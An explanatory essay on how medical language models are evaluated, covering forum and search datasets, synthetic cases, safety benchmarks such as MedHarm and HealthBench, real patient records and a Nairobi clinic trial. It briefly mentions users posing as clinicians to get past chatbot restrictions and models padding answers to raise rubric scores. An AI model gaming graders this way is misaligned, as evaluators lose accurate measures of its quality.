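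The tester also knows little about the writer. Most posts and searches don't state the person's ethnicity or income, and many omit age and sex, which makes them poorly suited to testing fairness. Paruchuri and colleagues could not always tell a patient from a student or a researcher. Some users also pose as clinicians to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did have each donor's self-reported age and gender.

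The people who wrote the text are not representative of patients. Posting on AskDocs requires good English, some confidence in writing and enough time to wait for a reply, which rules out many people who are very ill. HealthSearchQA contains only questions common enough for a search engine to suggest, so it tends to miss rare diseases and unusual phrasing. Malaria and tuberculosis hardly appear in any of the six sets that Rajkomar and colleagues examined. The donors in the ChatGPT study were crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young and male. A sample of health conversations from January probably includes more about diet and exercise than usual because of New Year's resolutions.

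Forum datasets go through a second selection, because they include only posts that a professional answered. Volunteers choose what to answer, and they probably prefer posts that are clear, interesting and answerable in a paragraph. If so, the confused and incomplete posts that would test a model hardest are the most likely to be left out.

### Consent, platform rules and training data

People post on AskDocs to get advice from a doctor, and few expect researchers to use their posts years later. A post may describe an addiction or an abortion, and anyone who searches for a distinctive sentence from it may find the author's account. Researchers need their institution's ethics approval before they can download MedRedQA, and the same condition applies to MedRedFlag. This adds some oversight but gives the people who wrote the posts no say.

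Platforms set their own conditions on the use of their data. Reddit changed its rules on bulk access to posts in June 2023, which makes it harder to extend the AskDocs sets with recent material. Microsoft did not class its work on the Copilot logs as human subjects research. It handled the logs inside its own systems after an internal privacy review, so outsiders can't check the results against the conversations.

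Donated data has the strongest claim to consent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had approval from a university ethics board, and a program on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before upload. But donors can consent only for themselves, and in Nigeria about 11% of women's health conversations were about a child or another dependant, who had not consented.

Public posts may also be in the training data of the models being tested. Google trained PaLM, the model on which Flan-PaLM is based, on text that included web pages and social media conversations. If a model's training data includes a copy of AskDocs, it may contain both a MedRedQA question and the physician's reply. The answers in MASH-QA may also be in training data because they come from articles on a popular website. This is less of a problem for HealthSearchQA because it has no answers to memorise, although many websites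 answer the same common questions.

Training on the web can lower a model's score as well as raise it, because the training data may contain a popular myth far more often than its correction. Researchers have used health myths from Reddit to test for this effect. Testers can avoid contamination by using posts written after the model's training data ends, but Reddit's newer rules make those posts the hardest to collect.

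## The case for synthetic cases, conversations and records

Forum posts and search logs contain only what people happened to write. Few describe a toddler who has swallowed a grandparent's heart tablets, and each post that does gives only one version of the case. Testers who invent the case can write a hundred versions, changing one detail at a time, such as the drug or the child's weight. Publishing these invented cases exposes no patient, unless a model trained on real records generated them and repeated parts of those records.

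Invented cases can also be used to test models that take actions. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and compares medical benchmarks, includes CHI-Bench, in which a model handles 75 simulated administrative cases from American healthcare. Some involve asking an insurer to approve a treatment, one of the jobs that exam-based testing neglects. An untested model doing this work in a hospital's own system could delay a patient's care.

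### How many cases a rare harm requires

A good model seldom makes dangerous mistakes, so a test needs many cases to find them. If a model gives dangerous answers to a fraction p of questions of some kind, the chance that it gives none in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. When a test finds no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

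A model that passes all 100 test cases could still have a failure rate as high as 3%. If it passes 5,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 dangerous answers in a million conversations. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure. A program can generate that many cases of one rare poisoning, which is more than any hospital sees.

Many studies are far too small to show that dangerous answers are rare. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared their medical model with junior doctors on 30 medication-safety vignettes, and an expert panel rated the model's answers higher for safety. Even if none of the model's 30 answers had been dangerous, its true rate of dangerous answers could have been as high as 10%.

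Invented cases are often not independent. A program that fills 50 templates with 100 combinations of name and age produces 5,000 prompts, but a model that handles one version of a template will probably handle the others. In the worst case, the 5,000 prompts provide only as much evidence as 50 independent cases, and finding no dangerous answers puts an upper bound of 6% on their rate. Grading errors also weaken the result. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, finding none in n independent cases gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

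The bound also holds only for the kind of case sampled. If a model answers 5,000 English questions about paracetamol overdose without a dangerous error, the bound does not cover the same questions in Hindi, or a user who mentions the tablets in passing while asking about sleep. Unlike a random sample of real conversations, a sample from a generator gives no bound for real conversations, only for what that generator writes.

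### Harmful requests

Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests consist mostly of invented text, because such requests are rare and the people who make them are unlikely to donate their chats. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the requests in MedSafetyBench (2024), each of which asks for something that would violate one of the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. For example, a request might ask for help telling an employer about a patient's depression, which would violate the principle that requires doctors to protect patients' confidences.

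Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* that MedSafetyBench mainly covers risks on the clinician's side. PatientSafetyBench covers the patient's side, with five categories of risk: harmful advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed practice, misinformation, and bias or stigma. These risks can arise even when the user has no bad intentions, as when someone sincerely asks what a rash is and receives a diagnosis that is far too certain.

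*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a set of 1,100 high-risk queries. Language models drafted the queries, then people removed those that were implausible, repetitive or too obviously harmful and rewrote the rest. The set has 110 queries in each of ten categories, including drug interactions, deliberate overdose and covert poisoning. Each query comes with a description of safe behaviour, which may be a refusal, a caution or a referral to medical help, so a grader can distinguish a model that only refuses from one that also helps the person find care.

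The team tested 15 models and used GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the queries, GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok 4.3 to 8.7%. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6%, while UltraMedical, a version of it with further medical training, gave them to 61.2%. A hospital that compared those two only on exam questions might well have picked the less safe one. Medical training doesn't always have this effect, since another medical version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%.

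GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to about two queries (0.2%), too few to show which categories are a problem for it. A model with no unsafe answers to the 110 queries in one category could still have a true unsafe rate of 2.7% there. The percentages also don't show how often models answer unsafely in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues rated 901 of the 1,100 queries as high or critical risk.

What counts as unsafe depends on the scoring scheme. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate 100,000 answers from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors reply to patients, under the scheme that accompanies PatientSafetyBench. The model rated only about 28% of them as safe. Some of the replies were surely poor, but part of the result probably reflects a standard designed for machines, since a confident diagnosis may be a fault in a chatbot even if it is normal practice for a doctor.

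### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models serve people who ask a chatbot about their health without harmful intent, as most do. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, a post on OpenAI's forum, it contains 5,000 conversations and draws on the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries. Language models generated many of the conversations. Others came from physicians trying to make models fail, or started from the search questions in HealthSearchQA.

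The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and assigned each one positive or negative points. A model grader scores each response the same way as with the warfarin rubric, and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations. Unlike an exam question, a rubric can award points for asking about missing details, such as how far along a pregnancy is.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, welcomed HealthBench because the exam sets were saturated. Models initially had much room to improve on HealthBench. In an early chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 out of 100 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2.

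HealthBench now leaves little room to measure improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), five recent models score between 55.8 and 58.3 on it, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. OpenAI believes that the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling", at which flaws in the test matter more than differences between the models. On a part of the benchmark that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians, all five score between 95.1 and 95.6. In 2026, *InclusionMed* tested eight models on HealthBench and dropped the benchmark because it barely separated them.

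The recent scores are also well below GPT-5's 67.2, although the newer models are very unlikely to have less medical knowledge. The length adjustment that OpenAI now applies doesn't explain the drop, since all five models score below 59 even without it. OpenAI adjusts for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a model can raise its score by padding. The adjustment raises Astra's score from 56.9 to 58.3, because answers under 2,000 characters earn extra points. Astra's answers average 1,760 characters, so they may meet fewer criteria than GPT-5's did. The grading may also have changed between the two tests.

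### What HealthBench Professional measures

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional (2026) for comparing the strongest models. It has 525 tasks of the kind clinicians give a chatbot, and OpenAI describes them as "real clinician chats". Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells a competing medical system, break down the set in *MDIA* (2026). OpenAI chose the tasks from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a chatbot. Of the 525 tasks, 236 ask for advice about a patient's care, 147 concern medical research and 142 involve writing, such as drafting a note.

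"Real" therefore means that practising physicians typed the messages, which makes the vocabulary and the choice of tasks more believable than a model's imitation would be. Some of the conversations may not have taken place during a patient's treatment. In 191 of the 525, the physician was trying to make the model fail. A doctor who invents a patient for this purpose knows which details matter and is likely to include them, as an exam writer would.

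OpenAI favoured conversations that its own recent models had handled badly, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 269 of the 525 as "difficult". This makes the test more informative, but a score of 60 doesn't mean that a model fails in 40% of ordinary use. The choice also puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in comparisons with other companies' models, because a question that OpenAI's models answered well and a rival's model answered badly was less likely to be included.

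Selecting questions that an older model answered badly can make progress in later OpenAI models look faster than it is. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some questions will have been selected because the older model happened to answer them badly in one run. The same model would score higher on those questions in a second run without having improved.

The disadvantage to OpenAI is probably limited, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. One version of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, scored 73.8 on the typical tasks and 61.9 on the difficult ones.

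| System | HealthBench Professional score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' written answers | 43.7 | At launch |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | At launch |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | At launch |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
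| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | September 2026 |

The September scores for other companies' models come from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI ran the Claude models itself. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, Opus 5 answered instead, so that score reflects both models. OpenAI reported a score of 63.4 for Astra in the post and later corrected it to 64.7 because it had set up the test incorrectly.

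All the September scores include the length adjustment, which leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and subtracts 1.47 points for every further 500 characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, 1,185 over that length, so the adjustment lowered its score by 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

The physicians' score of 43.7 is weak evidence that doctors give worse advice than these models, because a rubric rewards completeness and a busy doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows.

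Technical choices in testing can change a score as much as a new model does. In 115 of the tasks, the physician sends a follow-up message, such as a request to put the previous answer into a table. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a commonly used testing program passed only the last message to the model. When they passed the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 when one model graded the answers and from 52.2 to 58.5 when another did.

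*InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional as one of its five benchmarks. Its ten highest-ranked models all did better on communication with patients than on clinical decisions. Scores were typically lower for planning and carrying out treatment than for assessment and diagnosis, and an overall score does not show these weaknesses.

### Paired questions for bias

Fairness tests need matched patients, and an invented pair can be identical except for one word. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. In an imaginary test with 500 pairs, the patient is a white man in one version and a Black man in the other, and the model decides whether to offer strong pain relief. In 470 pairs it makes the same decision for both, so these provide no evidence that it favours one group. In the other 30, it offers relief only to the white patient 24 times and only to the Black patient 6 times. If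 race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The tester should also run identical pairs to measure how often the model makes different decisions about the same case.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA, the best-known collection of questions for this purpose. It consists of seven sets of questions designed to bring out bias, some written by people and some by language models, and two of the sets contain paired questions. Physicians, specialists in health equity and members of the public rated the answers of Google's medical models.

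For each pair, the raters also judged whether the ideal answers should differ. Sometimes they should, for instance when pregnancy rules out a drug. In other cases, a difference reflects an outdated belief. Laboratories in the United States long adjusted a standard estimate of kidney function for Black patients, and a model that still does so may underestimate how ill someone is. A program would misjudge such cases if it counted every difference as bias or accepted whatever older textbooks contain.

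Paired questions usually state the patient's race or income outright. In real use, a model is more likely to infer these from a name, a postcode or a style of writing. A model that treats patients equally when their race or income is stated may still respond differently to those cues.

### Artificial records and simulated patients

Synthea, a free program from the American research organisation MITRE, generates whole medical histories. It simulates each person from birth, using a flow chart, called a module, for each disease. The person moves between states in the module with set probabilities, based on public health statistics and clinical guidelines. In a diabetes module, for example, someone may develop high blood sugar in middle age, have a blood test at the next visit and start a drug. Synthea writes the diagnoses, test results and prescriptions in the formats that hospital systems use,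 so developers can test software on a million simulated patients without an ethics application.

These records contain little free text, but much of the important information in a hospital is in the notes. Testers can give a language model a list of facts about an invented patient and ask it to write the notes. The list then serves as the reference answer, whereas nobody can be sure what a real record has left out. To test whether a model will miss over-the-counter ibuprofen in a warfarin patient's record, for example, a tester can put it on page eleven of one copy, move it to page two in another and remove it from a third. Someone still has to check the generated notes, because the model that wrote them may have dropped or added a fact.

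A simulated patient is a language model that follows a script. The script gives the illness, the patient's age and background, what the patient will mention at once and what they will reveal only if asked. It may also make the patient anxious or impatient. The model being tested sees only the messages and has to ask for the rest. AgentClinic uses cases from MedQA, with one model playing the patient and another supplying test results on request. Some models' diagnostic accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their accuracy on the original exam questions because they had to gather the facts themselves.

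OpenAI uses simulated users to test how its models handle mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so the tests can reveal problems that develop over a long conversation. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so it can be high even when one message in a long conversation is seriously wrong. Simulated users may also express distress more clearly than real people do.

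### What the generator doesn't know

Synthetic records are usually too tidy. Real notes contain paragraphs copied from the previous year, conflicting drug lists and abbreviations that only one ward uses. Testers can add such faults deliberately, but only the ones they think of.

Rules-based generators miss events that nobody programmed. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared about 1.2 million synthetic Massachusetts residents, generated by Synthea, with published figures for the state. In the Synthea data, 63% of eligible people had been screened for bowel cancer, compared with 77.3% in reality. No synthetic patient had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, but 2.9% of real patients did. No synthetic patient with high blood pressure got it under control, compared with about three-quarters of real patients.

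Synthea has changed since then, but the cause of such gaps remains. One module may prescribe warfarin and another ibuprofen to the same simulated patient, but the record will show no resulting bleeding unless someone has programmed that interaction. Without it, a model would be tested on records that leave out the harm caused by a bad drug combination.

Language models contain more medical knowledge than any flow chart, but they exaggerate what is typical. For *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The patient was Black in 97% of the descriptions and a Black woman in 81%. Black Americans have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but many patients are white. A test built from these descriptions would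 hardly show whether a model recognises the disease in a white man. Newer models may exaggerate less, and a tester can set the demographic proportions by hand if reliable figures exist.

The same problem affects medical knowledge. If the model that writes the cases has never learned that a drug is dangerous with a certain food, it won't write a case about that interaction, and a related model used as the grader probably won't detect the error in an answer. Tests made this way are likely to miss mistakes that models share. *InclusionMed* excludes benchmarks generated entirely by AI. MedHarm and HealthBench rely on people to correct or supplement what models write, though those people may also miss a hazard that the models left out.

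Synthetic cases also cannot show how often a problem arises. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of invented cases of toddlers swallowing heart tablets. If one real conversation in 50,000 concerns such an accident, the model would give four dangerous answers per million conversations, but if one in 5,000 does, it would give forty. Researchers can estimate the 20% from invented cases, but they need chat logs, poison centre data or patient records to estimate how common these accidents are.

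## The case for real patient records

Patient records show how often rare events happen, and they are what a model will work from if a hospital uses it. The file of someone who has been ill for years may hold hundreds of entries by people who never spoke to each other. One entry may list a drug as current while another shows that a doctor stopped it, and a blood result may be missing because a different hospital has it. A model that handles invented cases well may still make mistakes on a file like this, and the most direct way to find out is to test it on real records.

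### Hospital records from Boston

The patient records most used by researchers come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital that works with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to prepare them for research. MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covers more than 40,000 patients who stayed in the hospital's intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor to MIMIC-III, which covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Version 2.2 contains 431,231 hospital admissions of 180,733 patients. Version 3.0 runs to 2022 and has 546,028 admissions, according to *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*, a study of heart surgery patients that used it.

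MIMIC-IV lists each patient's prescriptions, laboratory results, orders and billed diagnoses, along with bedside measurements for those in intensive care. Its free-text notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. A nurse's remark that a warfarin patient takes ibuprofen from the supermarket would probably be missing unless a doctor repeated it in the discharge summary, so MIMIC-IV is poorly suited to testing whether a model notices such remarks.

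To protect patients, the team shifted all of each patient's dates by the same amount. The intervals between events are correct, but researchers can place an admission only within a period of about three years. This matters for testing because a treatment that was standard in 2009 may be wrong now, and a model that recommends the current one will disagree with the record. The billed diagnoses also need careful interpretation, because professional coders assign up to 39 to one hospital stay, and Johnson and colleagues warn that their order is not a reliable guide to their importance.

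### Tests built on the Boston records

Researchers can turn a record into a test item by hiding part of it and asking the model to supply what is missing. CliBench (2024) does this for diagnoses, procedures, laboratory orders and prescriptions. It uses the decisions in the record as the reference answers, so a model that avoided a doctor's mistake would lose points. EHRNoteQA (2024) asks questions about patients' discharge summaries, and some questions require combining information from several hospital stays.

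The best-known of these tests is MIMIC-CDM, introduced in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024). It uses the records of 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and were diagnosed with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis or diverticulitis. The model first sees only the history of the illness. It must then choose what to request from the physical examination, blood tests and scans before it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

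The team tested Llama 2 and models derived from it because the data rules barred them from sending records to OpenAI or Google. On 80 patients, with all the information supplied at the start, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below that of four hospital doctors. When three of the models had to request the information, their accuracy on the full set fell further, for example from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on one disease by 7 points and lowered another model's on a different disease by nearly 11.

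These models are long out of date. Llama 2 Chat recognised only about half of the high laboratory results as high, even when given the normal range, and a current model is unlikely to do so badly. But *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) still uses the test, with every field that could give away the diagnosis removed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites it as evidence that strong diagnostic accuracy doesn't guarantee good performance in the rest of a clinical decision. That reads a little too much into the results, because the Llama models were also weak at diagnosis, although they did well on exams.

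MIMIC-CDM is also limited to patients with one of four serious conditions, so it can't be used to test whether a model would recommend surgery for someone with a harmless stomach ache.

A test can also combine real patient records with reference answers from a model. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV to test how well models judged urgency, chose a specialist and suggested diagnoses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the recorded level of urgency in 62.2% of cases from the patient's details and symptoms, and in 64.4% when it also had vital signs. The records did not state the right specialist, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet infer it from the final diagnoses, and four clinicians checked a subset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the models tested against those answers, which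 may have helped it.

The version with symptoms alone was meant to represent a patient at home, but the symptoms came from the history in the hospital's notes. A clinician writes that history after questioning the patient, and it is much more orderly than what people type into a chatbot.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

Hospital stays are short, whereas many prescribing problems build up over years in general practice. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, used the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The records contained codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and other events, but no free text. Patients with at least one recorded event in general practice had an average of 1,010 such events, and one had 31,438.

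The team tested gpt-oss-120b, which it could run inside the secure system that held the records. The model received a patient's whole history in date order and, without being able to look anything up, had to list any medication problems and propose what to do about them.

The team chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000, in three groups of 100:

- The first group had at least one known warning sign of risky prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma.
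- The second had no warning sign but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their practice.
- The third came from patients without a warning sign on whom the team had already run the model. It had flagged 50 of them as needing a change and had not flagged the other 50.

The team removed 23 patients with faulty data. A clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed the remaining 277 and found that 206 had a problem that needed action and 71 did not.

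The scoring had three levels. The first measured only whether the model flagged patients who had a problem. It flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, and left 59 of the other 71 patients unflagged, a specificity of 83.1%. The second level measured whether the model identified the right problems. It identified them completely for 121 of the 206 patients. For the other 85, its list was partly right but included false problems or missed real ones. The third level assessed the model's proposed action for the 121 patients whose problems it had fully identified. The action was correct for 71, partly correct for 46 and wrong for 4.

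Adding the 71 to the 59 patients the model correctly left alone gives 130 fully correct outputs out of 277, or 46.9%. A hospital would think far better of this model if it saw only the sensitivity and specificity than if it read the recommendations.

The team found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Stopping methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist who managed the disease |
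| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had come off nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Identifying Monomil XL, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Reaching the right goal by an unsafe route | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

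Exam questions are best at testing for factual errors, which made up only 25 (14%) of the failures. The model made the ramipril error even though it had been told in its instructions that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose. The instructions may have caused some of the other failures, since they required a specific action and ruled out vague advice or simple referral. A model that could ask for more information might have avoided many of the 51 failures in the first row.

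A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had carried out the advice unchecked, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm. The model did worse on patients taking more drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

The team also tested fairness by adding a line to each record that gave the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The average scores on a separate automatic scale were nearly identical, at 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. This is reassuring, but the advice to individual patients could still have changed. Such changes would be hard to detect here because the model's output often varied between runs on the same record.

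### From a risky sample to a population

In the NHS sample, 74% of patients had a medication problem, but that rate doesn't apply to all adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The team chose a third of the sampled patients because they had shown a warning sign seen in only about 4% of all patients, and another third because they resembled that group. This is an efficient way to study failures, since a random sample would include many people who take no drugs. Estimating the rate for all adults would require weighting each group by its share of the population.

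After exclusions, the third group had 51 patients the model had flagged, 46 of whom had a real problem, and 44 it had not flagged, none of whom had one. The model flagged 46.3% of the larger set these patients came from, so the estimated share of people with a problem is 0.463 × 46/51, or about 42%. Specificity rises from 83.1% to 92.3% because the model raises fewer false alarms about people with simpler records. Strictly, these estimates apply only to patients without a warning sign, but nearly all patients have none.

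Normand and colleagues did not reweight the 46.9% figure, and doing so would change it considerably. The model was fully correct for 71 of the 206 patients with a problem, or 34%. If the same rates held in the population, the share of fully correct outputs would be about 0.42 × 34% + 0.58 × 92%, or 68%. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be higher because ordinary patients take fewer drugs. A clinic using the model only for its most complicated patients should still expect a figure closer to 47%.

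Reweighting can't make up for a small sample. Finding no missed problems among 44 unflagged patients leaves an upper bound of 3/44, or about 7%, on the rate of missed problems in that group, by the same rule that applies to invented cases. At that rate, the model's sensitivity in the population would be about 92% instead of 100%. The estimates also depend on one clinician, who saw the model's answers while judging them and may have agreed too readily that there was a problem.

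### Consultations with specialists

The NHS study examined one model closely. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that can compare many models by the harm their advice could do. The test uses electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's chart. The figures here come from the paper's revised 2026 version.

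Physicians searched 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care and picked 149 suitable cases. They changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could recognise the patients. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which produced 1,000 variants.

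The cases are somewhat tidier than the original consultations. Reviewers added missing details or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of cases, and kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the recommendations. The cases therefore probably leave out questions that specialists disagree on, which are common in practice.

To build the rubrics, the team asked eight language models for good and bad advice on every case and condensed the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 7 to 9 appropriate. The rating also reflects the possible harm from an error of omission or commission, which is mild at 3 and 7, moderate at 2 and 8, and severe at 1 and 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

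The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Both are weighted by severity, with mild actions counting 1, moderate ones 8 and severe ones 24. Uncertain actions count a third, and a partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, gets half credit. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either measure is low.

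Suppose a doctor asks about a man on warfarin who has been taking ibuprofen and whose gums bleed. This invented rubric has four actions.

| Possible action | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the ibuprofen | 9 | 24 |
| Test how slowly his blood clots | 8 | 8 |
| Explain which signs of bleeding need urgent care | 7 | 1 |
| Order a brain scan | 3 | 1 |

One model recommends everything except stopping the ibuprofen, and a second recommends only stopping it. The first answer looks more thorough but would leave the patient in danger. Its precision is 9/10 (90%), but its recall is 9/33 (27%), so its F1 score is 42%. The second answer has a precision of 100% and a recall of 24/33 (73%), so its F1 score is 84%.

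Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 recent general and medical models and four commercial tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases in which the advice could have led to severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The four search-based tools had the lowest error rates, with no clear differences among them. Every model did worse on variants of the cases than on the originals, although the right advice was the same.

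The team also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system tested. A model that refused every question would get the same result.

The rates do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would be severely harmed. A doctor may know to do something the model left out, and the model grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the models may not have treated as part of the question. The general models improved when prompted to give complete advice.

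The variants of a case, like prompts made from a single template, are not independent. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. With 11 versions of each case, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones. The best system's 2.9% therefore corresponds to roughly three cases in 100. The team has published some of the cases and holds out the rest.

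### What records leave out

A patient record shows what happened after one decision, but not what would have happened after another. If a patient on warfarin kept taking ibuprofen and never bled, the combination may still have been a bad idea. Similarly, when a model tested on MIMIC-CDM requests a scan that the doctors never ordered, the dataset has no result to return, even if the request was sensible.

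Researchers can't judge a model's recommendations simply by comparing patients whose treatment matched them with patients whose treatment didn't, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are. If a model recommends surgery and the patients who had surgery died more often, the likely reason is that they were sicker to begin with.

Other facts never reach the record, such as whether the patient takes supermarket painkillers or the tablets on the list. In one NHS case, a 32-year-old woman had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier and was still receiving the contraceptive pill. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately. The reviewer pointed out that she might no longer be pregnant. The record didn't settle the question, and a good doctor would have asked her.

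Records that contain only codes leave out even more. A code can show that a doctor stopped a drug but seldom why, and the reason may be in a letter or a typed note. Some of the NHS model's mistakes probably come from this missing information. For example, its input didn't include the goals of care for a dying patient or the full records of specialists who managed some of the drugs.

Missing text also makes reference answers harder to find. Before turning to a clinician, Normand and colleagues checked whether codes from past medication reviews could supply the answers. The codes were useless for this purpose, because patients' drugs changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as having found a problem and after 30.2% of those coded as having found none.

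### Live use in Nairobi

Randomised trials can show the effects of different advice, but few studies of any kind examine language models in live clinical use. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched the peer-reviewed literature up to April 2025 for studies of models used in actual care and found four.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published soon afterwards, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health (the two groups in its main table total 39,579). Most care there comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool based on GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible danger, and the clinician had to acknowledge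 it before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others it ran invisibly, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

Independent physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

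In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians were leaving many red warnings unresolved, in part because the tool responded slowly when many people used it at once. Penda made the tool faster, and managers coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The model was the same throughout, so no test on stored records could have predicted this improvement.

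The study did not clearly show that fewer errors in the notes led to healthier patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians judged care only by what clinicians had written, and a tool that prompts clinicians for missing details will lead to fuller notes. OpenAI paid for the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda carried it out. They found no case in which the tool's advice directly caused harm. The news site iAfrica reported that two patients died during the study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's warnings.

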